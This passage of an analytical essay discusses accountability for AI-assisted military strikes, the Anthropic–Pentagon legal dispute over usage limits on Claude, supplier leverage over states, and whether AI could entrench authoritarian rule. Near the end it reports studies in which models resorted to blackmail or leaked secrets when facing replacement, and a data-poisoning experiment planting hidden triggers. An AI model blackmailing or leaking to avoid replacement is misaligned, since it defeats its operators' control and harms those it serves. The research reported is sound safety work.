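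Sparrow adds the moral premise that an army may kill people in war only if someone can justly take responsibility for the deaths, and concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

Minab doesn't fit this argument. The missiles hit the building their operators had aimed at. The error was in a record that people had kept and failed to correct, even though one analyst had seen the evidence that it was wrong. Lavender fits somewhat better, because an officer might not know why it had given someone a high score. But if the testimony is right, senior officers knew roughly how often it was wrong and chose to use it with very little checking. So they could predict that it would wrongly mark thousands of people, though not which ones.

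### Are commanders responsible for what they deploy?

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander controls an outcome if it depends on the commander's choice, even without controlling each step that leads to it. If sending a weapon into a town will reliably lead to deaths and keeping it at base will not, the commander controls whether people die, even though the machine selects the victims. People already judge human orders this way. They blame a general who sends undisciplined troops into a town full of civilians, even if he did not know which soldier would shoot.

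This seems right whenever the commander knows the risk or could easily find it out. The harder case is a weapon that passed careful tests and then failed in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller suggest in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that such a weapon is like a bridge that engineers built to a proper safety standard. If such a bridge fails, perhaps nobody is to blame, but this is true of many accidents and doesn't make it wrong to build bridges.

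The comparison with a bridge is less reassuring for war, because people who use a bridge benefit from it and can usually help decide how safe it should be. Civilians in Minab or Gaza have no say in how many errors a foreign army tolerates. It therefore seems fairer to require the army to explain the failure and compensate the victims even when nobody deserves blame.

Together, these replies narrow the responsibility gap to cases in which everyone took reasonable care. Such cases may become more common if weapons learn during a war or interact with each other in ways that nobody can test. None of the three cases above is clearly one of them.

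### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that the wrong person takes all the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame, even if they had little real control, and this protects the system and the organisation that designed it.

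One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane. Many people blamed the pilots, but Elish argues that the automation had also left them unprepared to take over.

Something similar could happen over Minab. The easiest people to punish would be an analyst who failed to update the database or an officer who approved the target without questioning it. Both might deserve some blame. But the officer had very little time, nobody had passed on the 2019 note, and other people had removed the staff whose job was to look for civilians. Rules that require a human to approve each strike can make this problem worse if the human has time only to agree, because their main effect is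 then to supply someone to blame.

Palantir also has an interest in where the blame falls. Louis Mosley, who runs its British and European business, told the BBC that "responsibility always remains with the military organization", according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* (2026). That is the usual legal position, but it leaves open whether the company helped create unrealistic expectations of its software.

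Senior officials could also use the software to deflect blame. "Overreliance on AI" sounds like a technical mistake by junior staff, but the decisions to attack 1,000 targets in a day and to dismiss the civilian-protection teams were political. Nobody is known to have taken the blame for Minab, so it isn't yet an example of a moral crumple zone.

### Did anyone commit a crime?

War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, so that courts do not treat every honest mistake by a soldier as a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors usually have to prove that the accused intended to attack civilians or knew they would be hit. Some other courts accept recklessness, meaning the accused knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did so in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, whose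 troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. Carelessness alone is not enough under either standard.

The UN investigators' finding about Minab depends on recklessness. They attributed the crime to "the US", but courts convict people of war crimes, not states, so a prosecutor would have to show what a particular American officer knew. If the Pentagon officials are right, the people who approved the target were confident that it was military, which would make them careless rather than reckless. The analyst who had noticed the changes did not choose the target, and criminal courts don't usually convict someone by combining their decision with another person's knowledge.

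Senior officials probably knew that a hastily prepared list of 1,000 targets would contain some mistakes, but that isn't the same as knowing that a particular building might be a school. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if someone had warned them about outdated records and they had gone ahead without further checks. The unpublished report might reveal whether this happened.

*Command responsibility* lets courts punish commanders for crimes they did not order. It applies if subordinates committed a crime and their commander knew or should have known about it but failed to prevent it or to have it investigated and punished. A commander is therefore not liable under this doctrine if several subordinates were careless but none committed a crime. The doctrine also works badly for autonomous weapons, because a machine can't have the criminal intent that the underlying crime requires.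 But if someone at Minab was reckless, a commander who learned of this and did nothing could be liable for failing to punish it.

Few courts could hear the case. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the ICC. Iran could accept the court's authority over crimes on its territory, but this could expose its own officials to prosecution, because the same UN investigators found that the Iranian authorities had committed crimes against humanity when they put down protests. The main remaining option is the American military justice system, which can punish neglect of duty without proof of intent, but commanders and their legal advisers would have to bring the charges.

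### What the state owes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, regardless of who made the mistake or whether anyone is guilty of a crime. International humanitarian law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A state that fails to do this breaks the law and owes full reparation, which can include compensation and an apology. An honest and reasonable mistake does not break this rule, but a breach seems very likely at Minab, because anyone who looked could have seen the walls, the playground and the school's website. The state is responsible even though the analyst and the reviewers were different people.

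Enforcing this responsibility is harder. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's automated combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 treaty between the two countries. They settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

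Iran can't easily do this again, because the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2018. The families would also struggle in American courts. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by relatives of people killed on the airliner against the government and companies that had built Aegis. The judges held that neither had to pay for harm from combat. Palantir could probably rely on a similar defence.

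The Pentagon can make voluntary payments to civilians it has harmed. Congress set aside $3 million for these payments in 2020, and the Pentagon reported making none that year.

### War torts

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a new kind of liability called *war torts*. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation even if no one is guilty of a crime. Crootof first suggested in 2016 that states should pay for serious violations caused by their autonomous weapons. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to civilian harm in war more generally, including harm from lawful attacks.

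The 2016 proposal would not have covered Minab, because people chose the target and a Tomahawk is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. The broader proposal would cover it, and the families would have to show only that an American attack had killed their relatives, which the missile fragments strongly support. They would not need to know who had trusted Maven or why. In the airliner settlement, the United States paid $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each other victim. At the same rates, compensation for the 156 deaths that Drop Site News counted would total between $23 million and $47 million, before adjusting for inflation.

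Rich states might treat compensation as a fee for killing civilians, but they usually pay nothing at present, so requiring payment would still be an improvement. A fund that paid without an inquiry into what went wrong could also remove the pressure for an investigation, which is a reason to keep compensation separate from criminal inquiries. The greater difficulty is getting states to agree. The United States has no obvious reason to accept an international body that could make it pay for every civilian it kills by mistake.

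### Does AI cause the gap?

Armies made very similar mistakes before they had such software. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency and had its correct street address, but it used an unreliable method to locate that address on a map and picked out the embassy instead. Military databases did not show that the embassy had moved there. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target, but they did not reach anyone who could stop the attack. No AI was involved, yet the outdated record and the lost warning closely resemble those at Minab.

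The United States responded very differently after it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. President Clinton apologised within days, and by the end of the year the United States had agreed to pay 4.5 million dollars to the victims and their families and 28 million for the building. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six. China was a nuclear power with which the United States wanted good relations, whereas the families in Minab are citizens of an enemy state.

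The United States has investigated itself better in the past than it has over Minab. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon published a long, partly censored report within seven months and disciplined 16 people, though it prosecuted none. But Kunduz was an exception. The New York Times obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian harm in Iraq and Syria for *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021), and none contained a finding of wrongdoing or mentioned disciplinary action. After the 2014 war in Gaza, Israeli military prosecutors received roughly 500 complaints about some 360 incidents, and the only known charges were against three soldiers accused of looting.

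Armies investigate themselves when their strikes kill civilians, and victims in weak or hostile countries can't force them to publish anything. This problem is older than AI, and inquiries into strikes made without AI mostly weren't much better, so AI is probably not the main cause of the accountability gap.

AI still seems to make the problem worse. An army that can process 1,000 targets in a few days will probably make more mistakes than one that can process 100, even if its error rate is the same. If the number of investigators doesn't grow, each mistake gets less attention. Automation bias may also lead reviewers to check less. The database's owners, the reviewers and the supplier can then each blame the others. And if an army doesn't record where it used the software, as in al-Rawi's case, investigators can't trace responsibility at all.

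Supporters of military AI reply that better information should save civilians. This is plausible, since software that compared the database with recent pictures and public websites could have flagged the school in Minab. But the benefit depends on armies using the time the software saves to check targets rather than to carry out more strikes. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American uses of AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. That harm increased when the military introduced AI, but the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the increase may have had other causes.

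Most of the remedies therefore don't require a solution to the philosophical problem. An army could record what its software suggested for each target, restore the civilian-protection teams and make their review compulsory for targets chosen in advance. Outsiders could investigate the worst cases. The defence bill before the House of Representatives would make the Pentagon give the armed services committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, and in October it still described the investigation as ongoing. A deadline that ran from the date of the strike would be much harder to avoid.

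## Can the companies that supply AI check the states that use it?

Palantir says it isn't responsible for the data behind the American missile strike on the school in Minab. Anthropic, another American company that supplies the Pentagon, tried to limit in advance what the military could do with its language model, Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest test so far of whether a company can restrain a government that wants its AI.

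### The two uses Anthropic refused

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, under a policy that allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which press accounts usually call fully autonomous weapons. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

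In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on the department's use of Claude and allow it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. That objection could disappear as models improve. Anthropic also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, agencies can already buy location data without a warrant, and a model that easily combined such records could track millions of people without breaking any rule. A contract for "all lawful uses" would allow this. It would also allow many autonomous weapons, since the Pentagon's own directive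 doesn't ban them.

Anthropic's limits were narrow, though. They did not protect foreigners from mass surveillance, and they would not have prevented a strike like the one on Minab, because people approved the target.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were contradictory, because the label implied that Claude was a danger to the military while using the Act implied that it was essential.

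Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

### Why two courts disagreed

Both laws let the government exclude a supplier whose product could endanger its systems, but they define the danger differently. Section 3252, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and ends its list with "or otherwise manipulate", according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

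Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation on 27 August. She held that the law covers covert acts such as hacking, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

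On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. The majority decided that a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, and that Anthropic did so by deliberately training Claude to refuse some tasks. Katsas saw no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

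Henderson read "otherwise manipulate" as covering only hostile or deceptive acts like the others on the list, just as a courthouse sign that bans "knives, guns and other objects" doesn't ban umbrellas. She warned that the government could now label as a risk any contractor that enforces terms it dislikes. The National Law Review adds that a software company able to cut off customers who don't pay might also count as a risk. Henderson's reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, though the majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law said "adversary".

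The courts reached opposite results on the designations because they applied different laws, but they also disagreed about the government's motives. Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the government acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, and noted that it had kept doing business with the company through years of the company's public advocacy.

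The two courts also emphasised different facts about the technology. Lin described the usage limits on Claude Gov as purely contractual. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The majority stressed that Claude is trained to refuse some requests, and had refused some tasks for government users. Both descriptions can be true, because a model keeps its training wherever it runs. But in the one refusal that Lin discusses, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

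Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon work. On 13 October it asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

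### Should a company be able to say no?

The government's best argument is that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the military operates. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a president, and the next executive to impose limits may have worse reasons. Judge Katsas wrote that the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They did not want to manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*.

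An army also needs to know before a battle starts what its software will do. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for exceptions to the company's limits. If so, the arrangement would work very badly during a missile attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

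The concern about reliability is reasonable, but it isn't specific to Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The same is true of every large language model, including those the Pentagon bought instead.

The best argument for letting suppliers set limits is that sometimes nobody else does. Congress and the courts have left large gaps in the limits on surveillance, such as for data the government buys. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model fails. And a company that declines to sell its product for one purpose doesn't have a veto if the government can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

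The case was largely about the penalty for refusing, since nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. Cancelling the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million, while the company estimated that the wider bans would have cost it billions in 2026 alone. The D.C. Circuit majority doubted that the designation had done much harm, because Anthropic's reported value had since risen above $900 billion. A small company might not survive the same treatment, so it would have good reason to accept whatever terms the Pentagon offered.

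Even a company that is free to refuse is a poor substitute for law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that people's privacy should not depend on private negotiations between officials and executives. A supplier also isn't a forum in Bovens's sense, because the state doesn't have to explain its conduct to the company. Anthropic could refuse to take part in mass surveillance, but it couldn't see how officers used Claude, so it would have struggled to find out if they were already using it for that purpose.

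### What other suppliers did

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The agreement allows use for "all lawful purposes". It bars OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, but this adds little because that policy is so permissive. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. The clause goes further than current law, so Anthropic's refusal may have indirectly improved a competitor's contract, although the people the clause protects can't enforce it.

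OpenAI said it would run the models in the cloud, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff involved. This may give it more technical control than Anthropic had, even though its written limits are weaker. In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

Google has moved from refusing military work to accepting it. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, it decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used its software to analyse drone video. It also promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Other companies continued the Maven work, and Palantir built the targeting system that the Pentagon now uses. Google dropped its promise in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

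Microsoft intervened after a customer had misused its product. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic-eavesdropping agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It investigated again, and on 25 September it cut off some of the unit's storage and AI services.

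This is the best example of a supplier checking a state, but it depended on journalists. Microsoft said it did not read its customers' files, so it had not known what the recordings were. It also acted too late to secure the data. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article and planned to store them with Amazon.

Starlink, a satellite internet service rather than an AI product, shows how much power a supplier can have in a war. Ukraine's army relies on it for communications and for controlling some drones. In September 2022 Elon Musk, who runs Starlink's owner, SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. He said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in areas that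 Ukraine was trying to recapture that autumn. SpaceX denied this. In February 2026 SpaceX helped Ukraine by blocking unregistered terminals, many of which Russian troops were using.

People who admire Anthropic's refusal may dislike Musk's, and vice versa. In both cases, an unelected executive limited what a government could do in a conflict. However, the Pentagon could turn to other AI companies, whereas Ukraine had no real alternative to Starlink. A refusal is therefore easier to defend when the supplier has competitors, but it is also less likely to stop the government from doing what the supplier objects to.

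If each of five suppliers independently has an even chance of refusing a certain use, the chance that all five refuse is only about 3 per cent. In practice, suppliers influence one another's decisions. A shared industry standard would make joint refusal more likely, but the chance to take a competitor's contract makes it less likely.

### Why it is hard to leave a supplier

A supplier's power after the sale depends on how it delivers the product. Microsoft stored Unit 8200's data on its own machines and SpaceX controls its own satellites, so either could cut off service quickly. Anthropic delivered a finished model to the Pentagon and could no longer access it. The company could refuse to provide the next version, but the old one would still work.

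The government also found it hard to give up Claude at once. Trump gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude in the attack on Iran that began the day after he announced the ban. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that it was contradictory to label its product a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it.

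The delay is partly because a replacement needs approval for classified work. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received its top-secret clearance, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. Contractors have also built Claude into their own products, which adds to the delay. The National Law Review says it is unclear whether the ban covers, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a military contract. Some contractors may remove every Anthropic product to be safe.

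A language model is one of the easier parts to replace, because it mostly takes in text and images and returns text. A platform such as Maven connects many databases, holds users' maps and target lists, and shapes how thousands of officers work. The Pentagon would probably find Palantir much harder to replace than Anthropic. The supplier hardest to replace has the most power to impose limits, but it may also earn the most from the system and have the least interest in limiting it.

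This dependence can make reversal easier or harder. A supplier can end a practice that the government wants to continue, as Microsoft tried to do. But when a later government wants to end a surveillance programme, it may face a long contract, data in a format that only the supplier can read, or a payment dispute like the one over San Diego's streetlight cameras.

### Would replaceable models help?

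*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes that states design military systems in which they can replace any commercial model. Wei and Shu worry that suppliers can influence military decisions by building in refusals, changing a model through updates, threatening to withdraw it, or hiding how it works. Officers may also gradually adapt their expectations to what a supplier's model will do.

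Their design puts software that the state owns between the model and the people who act on its output. Suppose an analyst wants a summary of activity at an enemy airfield:

1. The state's software labels each picture and report with its source and reliability.
2. It sends them to one or more commercial models, and converts the answers into a common format.
3. It checks the answers against the state's own rules, and sends doubtful or serious cases to more senior people.
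4. An authorised person decides whether to act, since no answer can trigger an attack by itself.
5. The software records which model and version it used, the prompts, the rules that applied and what people changed.

If a supplier withdraws its model or starts refusing tasks, the state connects another model and keeps the rest of the system. Wei and Shu want governments to test, before buying a system, whether a mission could continue if it lost any one supplier.

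The design would probably reduce the damage from a sudden withdrawal, especially if the military kept a second model tested and ready. It would help less with updates, because the Pentagon already decides when to install a new version of Claude. Officers would also have to learn what a replacement model tends to miss, since two models can make different mistakes with the same pictures. And a state would probably hire a contractor to build and maintain the software in the middle, which could become harder to replace than any of the models. Wei and Shu present a conceptual argument and have not tested the design.

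If models were replaceable, a state could more easily ignore a supplier's objections. The rule that a person must authorise each attack would be in the state's own software, so the state could remove it. Anthropic's concern about the government would therefore remain, even if replaceable models resolved the government's complaint about the company.

For accountability, the most useful part of the design is the record of what each model suggested and what people did with the suggestion. Central Command apparently had no such record of the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Congress could fund replaceable models on the condition that inspectors from outside the Pentagon can read these records. That would reduce the suppliers' power to limit the military, but it would give an elected legislature a better way to check the military.

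## Could AI make a shift in power permanent?

A government that can easily replace its AI suppliers has little reason to listen when one of them refuses to cooperate. Advanced AI might similarly make a ruler less dependent on soldiers, officials and allies, and some researchers think this could make oppressive rule permanent.

People often call a change permanent when they mean that it will last a very long time. *What is lock-in?* shows that even definitions of lock-in differ on this. One requires only that some feature of the world will very probably last for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel's stricter definition requires a single decision-making body at the top of the world order whose values never change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls humanity's loss of influence over its own future permanent only if people have also lost every realistic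 means of regaining it. By this standard, a regime could last for generations and ruin the lives of everyone born under it without being permanent.

### What has ended oppressive rule before?

Most totalitarian regimes, which demand complete obedience from the whole population, have lasted only a few decades, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. Oppressive rule has ended or softened for five main reasons, and advanced AI could weaken each one.

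- A leader's death. Stalin died in 1953 and Mao in 1976, and their successors killed far fewer people. An AI system could keep carrying out a dead leader's instructions.
- Elite defection. Generals and ministers can remove a ruler or stop obeying him. AI could do some of their work and watch the rest of them for signs of disloyalty.
- Revolt. Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fell in December 1989 after crowds rose against him and the army changed sides. Machines that always obeyed would not change sides.
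- Economic failure. A ruler who runs out of money can't pay his supporters. If AI and robots produced most of a country's wealth, he would need fewer willing workers and could ignore strikes.
- Outside pressure. Vietnam invaded Cambodia and drove out the Khmer Rouge in 1979. A state with a large lead in AI might be too strong to invade.

Elite defection matters most, at least for individual rulers. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16.

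Natural death is much less dangerous to a regime. *When Dictators Die* (2016), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92 per cent of cases. The communist parties of the Soviet Union and China also stayed in power after Stalin and Mao died. A leader's death is more likely to change how a regime rules than to end it.

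### Caplan's argument about successors

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this change is the main weakness of totalitarian rule. In a summary of his argument on Econlib (2005), he asked whether the short life of totalitarian regimes was inherent or accidental. He argues in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that they could have lasted much longer.

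Caplan argues that the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course because new leaders were no longer willing to accept the suffering these systems caused, and not, as is commonly believed, because their economies did not work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let farmers work for themselves, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control. Caplan thinks the Soviet leadership could have avoided collapse by considering only hardliners for the top job in 1985.

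Successors moderated partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this from its future leaders by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind, until a rival can overthrow it at little risk. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A totalitarian world government would escape it because there would be no freer country to compare it with and no rival to fall behind. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would nearly escape it too.

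Caplan also argues that better surveillance alone is unlikely to make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The greater danger to the regime was a party member who hid his doubts until he reached the top. Technology that exposed such people would therefore do more to preserve a regime than extra street cameras.

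Caplan had brain scans and genetic tests in mind. AI lie detection might serve the same purpose, and it would not need to be very accurate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 senior officials secretly want reform, and a test classifies 90 per cent of people correctly. It will flag nine of the reformers and 99 loyal officials. A court could not convict anyone on such a test, but a dictator could dismiss all 108 and leave only one secret reformer in office. He would lose many able officials, though, and those who remained would have a new reason to fear him.

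Caplan guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within 1,000 years and lasting for at least another 1,000. His estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not shrink, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country is left. For these estimates to be consistent, he must put the chance of a single world state at no more than about 20 per cent. He says they involve a lot of guesswork, but the differences between them show how much his argument depends on whether free rivals survive.

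### How could AI preserve a regime's goals?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, make a stronger claim about what technology would allow. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the intellectual work people do. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument has three main steps:

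1. Preserve the goals. Digital records can be copied exactly, so a regime can store its goals in many places and repair a damaged copy from the others. It could also store AI systems that understand those goals, and consult them when a new case is unclear.
2. Enforce the goals. AI systems that share them could do the work of officials, soldiers and police, and the regime could check these systems against the stored originals.
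3. Resist disturbance. An institution with enough power could prevent rebellions, repel rivals and keep spare copies in case of natural disasters.

The first step, keeping a record intact, is the easiest to defend. Suppose each copy of a record has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a year. If the regime keeps three copies and every year restores any that disagrees with the other two, it loses the record only when at least two copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 0.03 per cent each year, or about 0.001 per cent with five copies. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, but an attacker who gets into the software that compares them could change them all at once.

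Preserving a text doesn't preserve its meaning, however. Judges have read the same clauses of the American constitution in very different ways. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could also preserve the interpreter. A regime could save a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

But this method brings back Caplan's dilemma. Freezing the model is safe only if the regime has no rivals left. A frozen model would contain no information about later inventions, so the regime would fall behind any rivals who kept improving theirs. If the regime instead let its model keep learning, the model's goals might change.

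Finnveden and colleagues claim that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. They imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and give it the means to defend itself. An oppressive regime could reach the same position only if AI could replace the people whose refusal once mattered, the AI stayed loyal and secure, and no rival power remained.

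### Can AI replace the people who might refuse?

In 2025 AI could do only a small part of what officials and soldiers do. In March that year METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, reported that the best model it had tested could complete about half of the tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person an hour. It succeeded four times in five on tasks that take about 15 minutes. Models released since then can complete much longer tasks, but the gap between those two figures still matters, because a ruler can't rely on a police force that carries out only half its orders.

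Armed forces also need machines that can search a building or repair a truck. Anthropic warned the Pentagon that Claude was not ready for autonomous weapons. The warning seems credible because a supplier has no obvious commercial reason to understate what its product can do.

These limits may not last. METR found that the length of the tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, once better methods are counted, the best models improve each year as much as they would from a more than thirtyfold increase in training compute alone. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Progress may be much slower than that, but a regime that hopes to last for centuries could still benefit if AI overcame these limits later.

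A ruler could keep human farmers, nurses and engineers, and use machines to replace only the people who could remove him or who might refuse to shoot protesters. He would then have to please the technicians who maintained the machines instead.

### Would it stay loyal and secure?

A ruler could not fully trust the models of 2025. In June 2025, Anthropic published tests of 16 leading models from several companies, each acting as an email assistant at an invented firm. When the firm planned to replace the model, or the firm's goals conflicted with the model's instructions, models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets. This shows that giving a model a goal doesn't guarantee that it will obey its owner. The researchers designed these situations to leave few other options, so the tests don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

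Outsiders can also tamper with a model. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that planting about 250 documents in the training data was enough to give a hidden trigger to models of every size they tested. The trigger only made the models produce nonsense, and the largest model was small by the standards of the time. A hidden trigger in an army's software could be far more useful to a ruler's enemies.

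Developers may learn to prevent both problems, and a government that controlled all the world's computing would face fewer attackers. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a successful cyberattack on an automated army gives the attacker control of it, whereas most attacks only destroy an enemy's forces. Human armies are hard to capture this way because each soldier has to be persuaded separately. A ruler who replaces soldiers with copies of one model no longer depends on thousands of people who might refuse orders, but a single flaw in the model could compromise every copy.

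*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI agents can move across borders and multiply quickly, and secret police can't frighten them into confessing or obeying. This seems right about agents that nobody controls, although they still need computers that a government can switch off. But software that escapes a ruler's control will not necessarily free his subjects.

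### Would any rival remain?

To make its power permanent, a first mover in AI would need to keep its lead long enough to defeat or absorb its rivals. Caplan thinks this is very unlikely because modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world in that time. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that roughly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in mathematics and coding, about four months after OpenAI previewed it. Anyone could download DeepSeek's model, including people who opposed their own government.

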